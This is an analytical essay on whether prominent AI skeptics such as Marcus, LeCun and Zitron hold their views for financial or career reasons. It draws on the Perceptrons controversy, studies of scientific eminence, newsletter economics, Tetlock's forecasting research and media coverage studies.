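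### The timing test

If money produced these opinions, the money should have come first.

| Researcher | Doubts on record | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | 1998 and 2001, or 1992 by his own dating | Geometric Intelligence, mid-2010s; Robust.AI, 2019 |
| Chollet | 2017 | ARC Prize, 2024; Ndea, 2025 |
| LeCun | 2022 | AMI Labs, launched after he left Meta in 2025 |
| Brooks | 2017, about AI forecasts in general | Robust.AI, 2019, but also iRobot, 1990, and Rethink Robotics, 2008 |

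Marcus was already criticising neural networks when he was an academic with no company to promote. In a 1998 paper and in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he described training a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it did not copy the final 1, because nothing in its training had taught it that the last digit could change. A person who had seen the same examples would probably have guessed the rule "repeat the number". Marcus concluded that such networks don't learn rules that hold for every case, and he makes much the same complaint about LLMs.

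LeCun passes in a way that looks even better for him, because his employer's interest ran against his forecast. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026), he oversaw the development of Llama, Meta's family of LLMs, as head of the company's AI research group. All the while, Quartz notes, he "spent years arguing" that chatbots are little more than impressive party tricks. In 2023, the year Meta released the first Llama, his lecture slides included a short argument that LLMs are doomed. Suppose each word-piece that a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of *n* pieces stays on course is then

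(1 − e)ⁿ

If each piece of an answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 pieces has a 37 percent chance of being right, and one of 500 has less than a 1 percent chance. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them, so it doesn't apply to a model that rereads and corrects its work. It was a poor basis for predicting a permanent limit. But LeCun made the argument before AMI existed, so he wasn't making it to raise money for AMI.

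Chollet also passes the test. He wrote about the limits of deep learning in 2017 and published the ARC puzzles in 2019, both while working at Google, which he left in 2024. The test gives no clear answer for Brooks. He has had robotics companies since 1990, long before LLMs were worth forecasting, so he has never held his opinion of them without also having a commercial interest in robots.

These dates favour selection, but they don't show that the view began free of interests, because researchers have a stake in a research programme long before it becomes a company. Marcus wrote his doctorate with Steven Pinker, who had co-written a well-known attack on neural network models of language in 1988, so he began his career on one side of a dispute that affected jobs and reputations. At Meta, LeCun's colleagues were building JEPA systems, which needed computers and staff that managers could otherwise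 give to Llama. The timing test can rule out the billion dollars as the origin of LeCun's view, but not an earlier wish to see his own idea win.

The timing test also cannot detect hardening, the tendency to discount new evidence once changing position would harm one's career or business. Suppose two researchers are both 90 percent sure that LLMs will never manage some task. Three surprising results then appear, each three times as likely if LLMs will manage it as if they won't. The first researcher gives the results their full weight, so her odds fall from 9 to 1 down to 1 to 3, and she is now only 25 percent sure. The second has since founded a company on the forecast and gives each result half its proper weight, counting a factor of 3 as its square root, about 1.7. He is still 63 percent sure. Both pass the timing test because they held the view before the company existed, so the difference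 between them shows only in how they revise their forecasts.

Starting a company can also be evidence that someone means what they say. LeCun could have stayed at Meta on a salary and kept criticising LLMs. Instead he left to spend years on world models, which he could lose if his predictions are wrong. A person who privately expected LLMs to solve robotics by 2028 would be foolish to do that. This is evidence that he isn't misreporting his views, but it doesn't rule out motivated belief, since founders who have talked themselves into an idea start companies too. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because most of the money at risk belongs to investors and LeCun still has his university post. Founding a company mainly shows confidence in its product, and LeCun could believe that world models will work while thinking that LLMs might get there as well.

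### Perceptrons and the fight for funding

AI researchers had a similar dispute in the 1960s, with the sides reversed. Those who worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, forecast limits for neural networks. Olazaran (1991) reconstructed the dispute in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, using publications and interviews with many participants.

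That neural network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with money from the US Office of Naval Research. One version, the Mark 1, had a "retina" of 400 light sensors and 512 association units, each connected to at most 40 sensors. An output unit multiplied each association unit's signal by an adjustable weight, added up the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Training changed only those weights. At a press event in 1958, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and answered correctly 97 times out of 100. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

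Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had been at school with Rosenblatt and had worked on neural networks before turning to symbolic AI, argued with him at conferences for years. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what these machines could not do. The simplest example is "exclusive or", which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. No output unit that receives the two inputs directly, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t, can compute it. The unit must fire when only one input is on, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so t must be at least 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

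Minsky and Papert proved much more general results than this. To determine whether the number of active sensors is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one association unit connected to every sensor in the retina. To determine whether a figure is in one piece, it needs units connected to more sensors as the retina grows, and to many hundreds of sensors on a 100 by 100 grid. The perceptron was appealing because it combined many small, local observations, but these were not enough for either task.

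The theorems are correct, and they apply to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt had listed many of the weaknesses himself in 1962. He and others also knew that an extra layer could help. Exclusive or, for example, needs one additional unit that fires only when both inputs are on and cancels their effect on the output. But nobody had a good method for training the weights in several layers at once.

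Minsky and Papert had no theorem on whether adding layers to perceptrons would help. They offered "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and added that somebody might yet discover a powerful result that proved otherwise. This hedged forecast of a limit was wrong. In the 1980s researchers took up back-propagation, which works out how much each weight in each layer contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Today's LLMs are many-layered networks that learn this way. Minsky and Papert never tried to prove their intuition about extra layers, though Papert later recalled that when they tried to prove other intuitions about perceptrons, it sometimes took years to find out whether one was true or "seriously flawed".

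Minsky and Papert's interest in the outcome is unusually well documented because both talked about it. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" that didn't seem to be going anywhere, and that this was when he and Papert set out to work on the theory. Papert wrote in 1988 that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that part of their drive came from seeing funding and effort wasted on misleading projects. In his essay *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), which covers the same history, he says he is not a neutral observer. So competition for money influenced what they chose to study. Neither said that it also influenced their judgement that extra layers would be sterile. They may have thought the money was being wasted because they already expected the machines to fail.

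Neural network research was already in trouble before its two interested critics published their book, so the book alone can't explain the field's decline. A neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up when its funding ran out in 1966, and the Stanford engineer Bernard Widrow had already moved on to applying his methods to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt's main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, made grants of around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions on AI and preferred symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money well before the book came out. Minsky's arguments had been circulating since the late 1950s, so they may have done some of the damage earlier. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt,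 thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

The book mattered more for what people took it to prove than for what it proved. H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, protested in 1970 that the simple perceptron had been a "temporary handhold" and that Minsky and Papert had mistaken it for the finished structure. Few listened, and many researchers treated theorems about one layer as if they settled the prospects of neural networks in general. In a later article, Olazaran argues that this official version of the debate grew out of the rise of symbolic AI and helped to legitimise it. His sociology is debatable, because he holds that a position's technical superiority results from winning a controversy and can't cause the win. That leaves little room for the fact that Rosenblatt's side lacked a training method. But his evidence supports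 a useful distinction between Minsky and Papert's theorems and their intuition about extra layers. Readers could check the theorems without knowing about the pair's funding worries, but they had to rely on the pair's judgement for the intuition, which couldn't be checked in 1969.

Current forecasts of limits can be divided in the same way. If LeCun's group tests a world model, or Marcus shows that an LLM fails at some task, other people can repeat the experiment whatever they think of AMI or neurosymbolic AI. The further claim that no larger or modified LLM will ever succeed rests on judgement, much as Minsky and Papert's forecast did.

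### Do eminent scientists hold back rival ideas?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Historians and economists have found little support for one reading of this, that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested another reading, that leading scientists, while alive, keep newcomers out of their fields.

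They started with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Using an algorithm that groups medical papers by topic, they identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these 452 had been active. They matched these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who had not died, using criteria such as the scientist's age and the journal, year and citations of a key paper. They then compared how publication changed after a death with how it changed over the same years in the matched subfields. Publication in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the deaths. If it would otherwise have continued to do so, the difference is the effect of losing the scientist.

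After a star died, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. After about five years, the rise made up for the fall. Most of the additional papers came from people who had hardly published in the subfield before and who drew on newer work from elsewhere. Few came from the star's established competitors. The additional papers were good, at least by citations. The number that ended up among the most-cited 1 percent of all papers from their year rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

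Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders mostly stayed away by choice, because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Few of the stars could have blocked outsiders' grants or papers directly, since in the five years before their deaths only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that review grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals. The growth was largest where the star had been most eminent. It seemed to be smaller where the star's surviving collaborators sat on grant panels or held much of the subfield's funding, though many of those comparisons were too imprecise to be sure of.

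None of this measures what the stars believed or predicted. A star who encouraged new ideas might still have deterred people from trying them simply by being famous. The study is therefore good evidence that eminent scientists affect which ideas get tried, but it provides no evidence that they misjudge rival ideas, let alone that having a stake causes them to. Testing that would require collecting scientists' forecasts about competing approaches and comparing them with what happened, ideally alongside forecasts by equally expert people with no approach of their own to defend.

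The benefits for science are also less clear than the title suggests. The newcomers did not publish more in total, because they had moved over from other subjects, and their papers rarely overturned what a subfield already believed. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to other kinds of research. They expect insiders to have an advantage where the work depends on expensive, specialised equipment. Training the largest AI models fits that description better than most biology does.

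Minsky resembles one of these stars, and he said in 1981 that his book had "put a stop" to papers on perceptrons. LeCun is as eminent as Minsky was, but LLM researchers have gone ahead without his approval. On LLMs, he and Marcus are closer to the outsiders in the study, trying to draw people and money away from an approach that already has most of both.

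## What do skeptics earn and lose by being skeptics?

A skeptic with no rival technology to sell can still make money from doubting AI, through newsletters, books, podcasts and paid talks. Outsiders can see very little of that income. The sizes of Zitron's and Marcus's mailing lists are public, but their numbers of paying subscribers are not, and free subscribers bring in no money directly.

### Newsletters

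Zitron started *Where's Your Ed At* in 2020 with 300 subscribers and had 60,000 by the time he appeared on Guy Kawasaki's podcast in 2025. *The tech blogger who doesn't hold back* (Roush, 2025) reports that the *Financial Times* put the number above 75,000 that September. It had passed 80,000 by January, when Rose called him a cult figure in *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust* (2026). In *About Where's Your Ed At*, Zitron now gives 105,000 and tells potential advertisers that more than half of his subscribers open each email. He adds that he does not need advertising to support the newsletter.

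The home page of *Ed Zitron's Where's Your Ed At* offers a premium edition for $7 a month, $18 a quarter or $70 a year. Zitron's free essays, some of which take 45 minutes to read, open with a request to buy it. Each 1 percent of his mailing list that paid the annual price would bring in $73,500 a year before fees, but this report does not have the actual percentage.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has been unusually open about his income. In June 2026 a reader of his newsletter, Understanding AI, multiplied its 273,000 readers by 1 percent and by the annual price of $79, and concluded that Lee made about $215,000. Lee replied that the total was lower, since fewer than 1 percent of readers pay and many of those have a discount, and that it has to cover two salaries. He had no other significant income and was about to try advertisements.

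If the same share of readers paid for Zitron's newsletter as for Lee's, it would bring in less than $73,500 a year. But an angry columnist's readers may well be more devoted than those of a reporter who explains how things work, and Marcus's newsletter gives some reason to think so. Marcus reports in *Marcus on AI* that he has over 123,000 subscribers, and Reletter's directory entry, *Marcus on AI*, lists "thousands" who pay, which means at least 2,000, or 1.6 percent. At that share, Zitron would take in about $120,000 a year. His real share could be several times higher.

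Reletter lists no price for Marcus's newsletter, so the income from his thousands of paying readers can't be calculated. It also lists only free issues. If all the issues are indeed free, his paying readers are giving him something closer to a donation, presumably because they like what he stands for.

### Books, podcasts and talks

Zitron's earnings from his podcast and book are even harder to estimate. iHeartRadio owns and produces the podcast, *Better Offline*, and would not give the *Financial Times* its listener figures, Roush reports. His fee from iHeartRadio is not public either. Penguin Random House plans to publish his book, *Why Everything Stopped Working*, in mid-2027, and publishers seldom disclose advances. The publication date also matters because an author with a book in production, unlike a newsletter writer, cannot change position overnight and has to hope that the argument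 still looks good a year later.

Marcus has written six books, including *Rebooting AI* and *Taming Silicon Valley*. Another, *The Algebraic Mind*, was a technical work from a university press and is unlikely to have made him rich. Princeton University Press published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil*, and HarperCollins, a commercial house, published Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*. Each pair shares the earnings from its book. Narayanan and Bender are also professors, and any royalties add to university salaries that stay the same whether or not AI stalls. Without sales figures or contracts, we cannot tell whether those royalties amount to a month's pay or several years'.

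Conference organisers rarely publish speakers' fees, so outsiders can't tell from a list of appearances how much a well-known skeptic earns from speaking. The skeptic might earn more from a few corporate talks than from a year of subscriptions, or might give most talks for free.

### Zitron's two businesses

Zitron also runs EZPR, a small public relations firm he founded in about 2012. It specialises in persuading journalists to cover its clients. Most of these clients are technology companies, and some work in AI, according to Longreads' recommendation of WIRED's October 2025 profile of him. The profile describes this as an obvious contradiction that Zitron "doesn't hide but which he rarely discusses".

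Whether promoting AI companies contradicts Zitron's forecasts depends on what those companies sell. He distinguishes generative AI, which produces text and images, from the many older techniques also called AI. He could promote a company that uses machine learning to spot faulty parts and still believe that OpenAI will fail. Promoting a company that sells a chatbot would be harder to reconcile with what he writes.

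Kawasaki asked Zitron whether condemning the technology industry and pitching stories for it sometimes conflicted. Zitron said that he keeps the two apart "quite aggressively". He said he never covers clients in his newsletter or on his podcast, and never uses the show to help his PR work. When he hosted a live radio programme at CES, the electronics fair in Las Vegas, he said he invited journalists as guests before he pitched them any stories, so that no invitation could look like a reward for coverage. He said he would refuse Meta, Google and Microsoft as clients but would probably accept Apple, although he calls its App Store "evil" and says he would keep saying so.

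These rules cover favours to clients, but they can't stop his reputation in one business from helping him in the other. He told Kawasaki that clients seem to like his public profile because journalists know his work and trust him not to bring them rubbish. So his fame as a skeptic probably helps him sell publicity, including to AI companies.

His overall stake is hard to judge. His newsletter does better if people believe the AI industry is a bubble, but his firm does better if technology companies have money to spend on publicists. He would presumably lose some clients in a crash of the kind he predicts, which gives him a modest reason to hope he is wrong.

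Zitron's other income may also have made his skepticism possible, by letting him write for 300 people for as long as he needed to. He says he wrote "for the love of the game" and would go crazy if he didn't. His early numbers fit that, since money is an unlikely reason to start a newsletter for 300 readers.

### How subscribers could capture a writer

The worry about audience capture, though, is that rewards can change after a writer becomes popular. Programmable Mutter's *Why this is not a paid newsletter* quotes an interview in which Newton, who lives on subscriptions, said that whatever a reporter writes, "somebody has to want to pay you" for it. The academic who writes *Programmable Mutter* prefers to do it for free.

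Suppose a skeptical writer has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $70 a year. Six hundred loathe the AI industry and want to read that it is failing, while the other 400 mostly want to know what is going on. The writer publishes an essay predicting a collapse within the year. People who loathe the industry share it, and 100 more of them subscribe. Twenty of the 400 curious readers, or 5 percent, find the essay overdone and cancel. The writer has gained 80 subscribers, so he or she publishes another essay like it.

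Some months later, an AI model does something the writer had said was impossible. The writer admits it, and one in ten of the committed readers cancels. How much the writer loses by admitting the mistake depends on how many strong essays came before the admission.

| When the writer concedes | Committed readers | Curious readers | Cancellations | Yearly income lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600 | 400 | 60 | $4,200 |
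| After five strong essays | 1,100 | about 310 | 110 | $7,700 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why capture could get worse over time. Each strong essay attracts more readers who would object to a concession and drives away a few who would have welcomed one.

A skeptic who writes a newsletter can cater to an audience without lying. Newsletter services show which essays attracted readers, and it is natural to write more like them. To do so, the writer looks for cancelled data centres and failed products, and spends less time on things that worked. After two years, the writer knows a great deal about AI's failures and may sincerely be more pessimistic than at the start.

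A writer could also avoid audience capture by making concessions from the beginning. This loses 60 hard-liners but keeps an audience that will tolerate the next concession. The form of payment matters a little too, because monthly subscribers can cancel within weeks of an essay that angers them, while annual subscribers have until renewal to calm down.

Michał Zalewski, a security researcher quoted by Luu in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, argues that the surest way to gain a following is to take crisp positions that leave no room for doubt. He says that people don't get many podcast invitations for saying the market could go either way, and that a writer with a nuanced view will at best get no reaction and at worst get scorn from both sides. He describes a feedback loop in which a provocative stance wins attention, the attention encourages more provocation, and writers "self-radicalize"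 until the opinion is "an identity, a personal brand". Zitron is one of his examples.

Zalewski makes two claims here, and one could be true without the other. If nuanced writing doesn't attract readers, that is just audience filtering. Only the feedback loop is audience capture, and showing it requires evidence that a particular writer became more extreme as their audience grew.

Luu, a programmer who reviewed Zitron's forecasts and found most of them wrong, judges him "very good at saying what his audience wants to hear". That judgment fits either claim. Luu also read complaints on Reddit that people who post signs of AI progress in the forum devoted to Zitron soon get banned. If the complaints are accurate, a writer who looked there for reactions would find very little disagreement. Zitron describes himself differently in a Reddit comment that Luu reproduces. He wrote that he has never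 felt welcome in any "in" group, will fight cliques in whatever space he creates, and knows why he believes what he believes.

One easy check on the theory is to see which essays readers like best. In autumn 2026 the archive of *Marcus on AI* showed 153 likes for a November 5 post announcing that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". A post four days later about a scandal at Nvidia had 445, and a report on meeting the Pope had 466. Marcus's readers evidently don't reward a forecast of collapse above everything else. But likes don't measure subscriptions, and these are only a handful of posts from a dramatic few weeks. A real test would need the dates when people subscribed and cancelled, which only the writers and their newsletter services have.

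### Large audiences without extreme claims

Luu agrees with Zalewski about the incentives but doubts that writers have to follow them. Luu's counterexample is Simon Willison, a programmer who tests new AI tools and writes about what they can and can't do. Luu suspects that Willison has had the most widely read blog among programmers for the past three or four years, with a style that is roughly the opposite of clickbait. Luu guesses that Willison has a bigger audience than Zitron among people who use AI seriously. Luu, who tries to avoid extreme positions, had 610,000 unique blog visitors in a month, though an unknown share were bots.

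Willison also found a way to charge readers that does not depend on his opinions. His blog and main newsletter are free. In *25th May 2025* (Willison, 2025), he announced a monthly digest for people who sponsor him at $10 a month or more, on the principle that they would pay him to send them less. These sponsors are paying to save time. Conceding that a model is better than he expected makes the digest more useful to them, so he has little to lose by doing it.

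This is only a partly convincing answer to Zalewski. Willison is not a skeptic, and his readers are mostly people who have to decide which tools to use. They find out quickly if he is wrong, much like the heavy users of economic forecasts in the theory of Laster and colleagues. People who read about AI because they fear for their jobs or are sick of hearing about it have no similar way to tell when a writer is wrong. Luu concedes that Zitron reaches a kind of audience that Willison's style could never attract. Luu also recommends an AI critic who writes as "whitequark" and whose reasoning Luu considers sound, but observes that whitequark draws nothing like Zitron's audience, which is some evidence for Zalewski's view.

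Narayanan and Kapoor are a better test, since people buy their work because it is skeptical. In 2025 they renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology*, a milder phrase of their own. Writers trying to attract angry subscribers would be unlikely to drop the harsher name. Their university jobs may have made the decision easier.

Some readers object when a critic becomes harsher. Mori (2026), in *Blunt instruments of critique*, quotes a long-time reader of his technology blog who missed his measured older essays and found his stance on AI "especially black-and-white". Mori, who is a translator as well as a writer, accepts that his attitude has changed. He attributes this to changes in the technology industry and thinks that bluntness is sometimes necessary. It is hard to tell from outside whether the facts or the audience have made a critic angrier, but at least one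 of Mori's readers wanted him to be more measured.

### What criticism costs

Critics who have discussed money have mostly described losing it. Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer, wrote a critical book about AI that he calls moderately successful. Werdmuller quotes him in *Baldur Bjarnason talks frankly about the cost of writing critically about AI* as saying that the experience was "brutal" and that he will probably need a few years to recover financially. Bjarnason explains that the subject has none of the "opportunity multipliers" that other subjects have.

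The phrase makes sense given how technical authors usually earn a living. A book on a programming language may sell only a few thousand copies, but it advertises its author to companies that need training or advice. A book warning companies off AI is less likely to bring in such work, because the companies it reaches have decided not to spend money. Even if it sells respectably, its author can end up earning less than a duller book would have brought in.

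Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology and the media, has noticed that pieces critical of AI make people unsubscribe from his newsletter, and that most of the lucrative job openings have something to do with AI. He isn't sure that he regrets the criticism. An audience can pull a writer towards whatever it already believes, and many people who read about technology like technology. If Werdmuller gave in to the pressure he describes, he would become more enthusiastic about AI rather than more skeptical.

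In his reply to Newton, Marcus described ridicule and hate mail but gave no figure for any financial loss. The same post also shows the standing he has gained, since he complained that Newton had left out his six books, a place on the *New Yorker*'s list of the best books of 2024, and his testimony to the US Senate. Abuse and recognition can easily come together, since both follow from being well known.

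The best-known skeptic to lose a job is Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google. In 2020 she, Bender and several others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the bias, environmental impact and misleading fluency of ever larger language models. Managers wanted her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She left that December. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google said that it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research. Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, kept her job.

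The paper was mainly about harm, and Gebru lost her job over a dispute that also involved how Google treated its staff, so her case is weak evidence of what happens to someone who only predicts that AI progress will stall. It does show that a skeptic's risk depends heavily on the employer, because an AI company can dismiss its critics or stop them from publishing much more easily than a university can. Researchers at AI companies may therefore keep their doubts to themselves, in which case there are more skeptics than the public hears from.

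### Does skepticism pay on average?

Because of survivorship bias, readers who judge by the three or four AI skeptics they have heard of will probably overestimate how well skepticism pays. Those skeptics are known because they have big audiences. The sample leaves out people who started a critical newsletter and gave up after reaching 200 subscribers, as well as people who looked at Bjarnason's accounts and wrote about something else.

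The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 people start newsletters attacking the AI industry, and two of them earn $300,000 a year while the other 98 earn $1,000. The average is nearly $7,000, but a typical writer earns $1,000 for a good deal of work. An observer who knows only the two successes will think the whole group is in it for the money.

Nobody has collected the real figures, so the net reward for a typical skeptic is unknown. Lee's accounts suggest it is small. He has more readers than Zitron and Marcus put together, if the reader's figure of 273,000 is right. Yet neither he nor his colleague makes more than $100,000 a year from the newsletter, and he thinks both could earn significantly more doing other work. Lee isn't a skeptic, and a more partisan newsletter might turn more of its readers into paying subscribers, but most skeptics have far fewer readers than he does.

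AI skepticism seems financially risky as a career, though a few people earn a lot from it. Someone who cared only about money and knew the subject well enough to write about it would do better to apply for one of the jobs Werdmuller mentions. Most skeptics are therefore unlikely to have adopted the view for the income. The evidence fits better with people who were already skeptical choosing this work, particularly those who could afford the risk because a university, a PR firm or the sale of an earlier company was already supporting them.

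Skeptics who have already won one of the prizes are in a different position. If Zitron announced that the AI industry was sound, he would risk the list of 105,000 people he already has and the premise of much of his work, with a book on the way. Marcus, who still expects AGI to arrive eventually, has left himself more room to change his mind, but he too would disappoint many of the people who pay him. So the financial pressure not to revise a forecast falls mainly on the few skeptics the public hears most, even if skepticism costs everyone else money. That pressure may be growing, because interviewers have not held these skeptics to account for their mistakes. Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, complains that magazines still give Zitron soft interviews after years of failed predictions.

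## Do the media reward contrarian forecasts?

In the publicity model, news organisations give a lone dissenter more attention than another forecaster who agrees with the majority. Many people suspect that AI skeptics get airtime for this reason. The best-known evidence about which forecasters become famous comes from politics.

### Tetlock's famous experts

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts to forecast political and economic events, and he continued for almost twenty years to see whether their forecasts came true. According to the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap, 284 experts, from professors to journalists and from Marxists to free-marketeers, made 82,361 predictions. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

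Collins explains the method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, for example that an economy would grow by less than 1.75 percent, by 1.75 to 3.25 percent, or by more. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock then scored each expert on calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and they discriminate well if they give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. Both scores matter because someone who gives every outcome a one-third chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which outcome is more likely.

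The experts in Philip Tetlock's study did only slightly better than random guessing. They easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but lost to simple rules, such as assuming that the recent past would continue. When they were 90 percent sure of something, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, it happened about 70 percent of the time. Neither experience nor forecasting in their own field made them more accurate.

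Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong* quotes Tetlock as saying that style of thinking was the only trait that separated accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many smaller things and distrust grand theories. The foxes scored better on both calibration and discrimination.

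Experts with the biggest media profiles forecast especially badly. The investment research firm CXO Advisory also lists a positive correlation between overconfidence and media prominence in its summary of Tetlock's book. Tetlock reports that experts who tended to argue in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (r = .37) and less prominent in the media (r = .28).

These correlations are modest. Squaring r gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 14 percent for overconfidence and 8 percent for the limelight. If balance and fame both follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 experts in the more balanced half of the group would be in the less famous half, compared with 50 if there were no relationship. Many careful experts appear on television, so viewers can't conclude much about a particular guest from the invitation.

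The correlations also don't show what causes what. Tetlock wrote that causality "surely flows in both directions." He suggested that overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also be more eager to be quoted. In both explanations, though, overconfidence comes before fame. Audience capture would require fame to make experts more confident, which Tetlock's correlation neither establishes nor rules out.

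The survey setting makes deliberate misreporting less likely. The experts were answering a researcher's questions, and Collins notes that nobody was going to shame them in public for a mistake. They also had no applause to gain from a bold answer, so they had little reason to claim more certainty than they felt. The famous experts were probably overconfident in private too, which fits selection and motivated belief better than deliberate exaggeration for the media.

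Tetlock's figures are about confidence, and a confident forecaster need not be a contrarian. He asked Knowledge at Wharton to imagine a producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One is sure that fundamentalists will stage a coup within a couple of years. The other sees forces pulling both ways and thinks the status quo will probably last. Tetlock assumes that the producer will pick the first, and he is probably right, but the first expert's forecast is more dramatic as well as more confident. The producer might not have picked an expert who was certain that nothing would happen.

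Tetlock counts both "boomsters" and "doomsters" as hedgehogs, so a media preference for hedgehogs would help confident AI enthusiasts as much as confident skeptics. It would do little for a skeptic who thinks progress will probably slow but isn't sure.

Some programmes invite both kinds of hedgehog. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock described setting ideological opposites against each other to "let the sparks fly", which he considered entertaining but not particularly good for accuracy. Collins reports that in Tetlock's own data, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out. This partly supports the practice, but the result came from averaging many hedgehogs, and a television debate usually has only two.

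### Climate contrarians in the news

The best comparison with direct counts of contrarians in the news is climate change. In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) listed 386 prominent people who reject mainstream climate science and the 386 scientists with the most citations for climate research. They searched for both groups in about 100,000 English-language articles on climate change published between 2000 and October 2016.

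Some of the contrarians were politicians or business people, so the researchers repeated the count with the 224 contrarians who had published at least one relevant scientific paper and the 224 most-cited scientists. They also separately counted articles from 30 mainstream outlets, such as *The New York Times*, the BBC and Fox News.

| People counted | Outlets | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists | Difference |
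|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 in each group | All | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians 49% ahead |
| 386 in each group | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians 1% ahead |
| 224 in each group | All | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians 5% ahead |
| 224 in each group | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists 38% ahead |

Almost all of the contrarians' lead in media coverage came from blogs and smaller sites. Among people with a research record, mainstream journalists turned to the leading scientists more often than to the contrarians, but by much less than the gap in expertise would justify. The 224 scientists had published almost four times as many papers as the 224 contrarians.

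The 49 percent figure probably exaggerates any reward for dissent because of how the researchers chose the two groups. They picked scientists by citations, which people can accumulate without speaking to a reporter. They picked contrarians who had spoken at a think tank's conferences, been lead authors on a contrarian report, or been profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. People get onto lists like those partly by being in the public eye. The count also includes articles that mention a contrarian only to dismiss them, as Petersen and colleagues acknowledge.

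They also looked for false balance, in which a reporter gives equal space to two sides that are far from equal. In a closer reading of 2,256 articles from six large news organisations, they found people from both lists in only about 7 percent of articles at most outlets, and in 12 percent at *The Wall Street Journal*. The true figures may be higher, since a reporter could have balanced a listed contrarian with a scientist who wasn't on the list.

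The comparison with AI is weak. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet, and an earlier study that Petersen and colleagues cite put the unconvinced at 2 to 3 percent of researchers. That agreement provides a standard for saying that contrarians get too much coverage. AI forecasters have no such standard because they disagree about whether and when LLMs can reach general intelligence. They are also predicting the future, whereas much of the climate consensus concerns warming that has already happened. Giving both sides of the AI debate equal time isn't false balance, because the question is still open.

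It isn't clear who in AI would count as a contrarian and who as an established expert. A ranking of AI researchers by citations, like the one Petersen and colleagues made of climate scientists, would put LeCun among the experts and leave out Altman, who runs OpenAI but isn't a researcher.

### Who gets quoted about AI?

Studies have mostly found that AI news gives people from companies more space than it gives critics. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British outlets, which found that nearly 60 percent of articles centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

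More recent work found a larger share for scientists. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined 1,588 articles from eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Coders recorded every interpretation of AI and who had offered it. Journalists offered 62.6 percent of the interpretations, business people 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent, experts from outside science 6.3 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. Of the interpretations that didn't come from journalists, business people offered a little over a third and scientists a little under a third.

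Counts of this kind depend heavily on the method. When Zai and colleagues used software for a similar count, politicians ranked first, at 32.8 percent, because the program included people who were the subject of a sentence even if they hadn't offered an opinion. Quoting a scientist also doesn't necessarily mean quoting a skeptic. The scientists in these articles spoke in favour of AI more often than against it, although they were also among those who raised its uncertainties.

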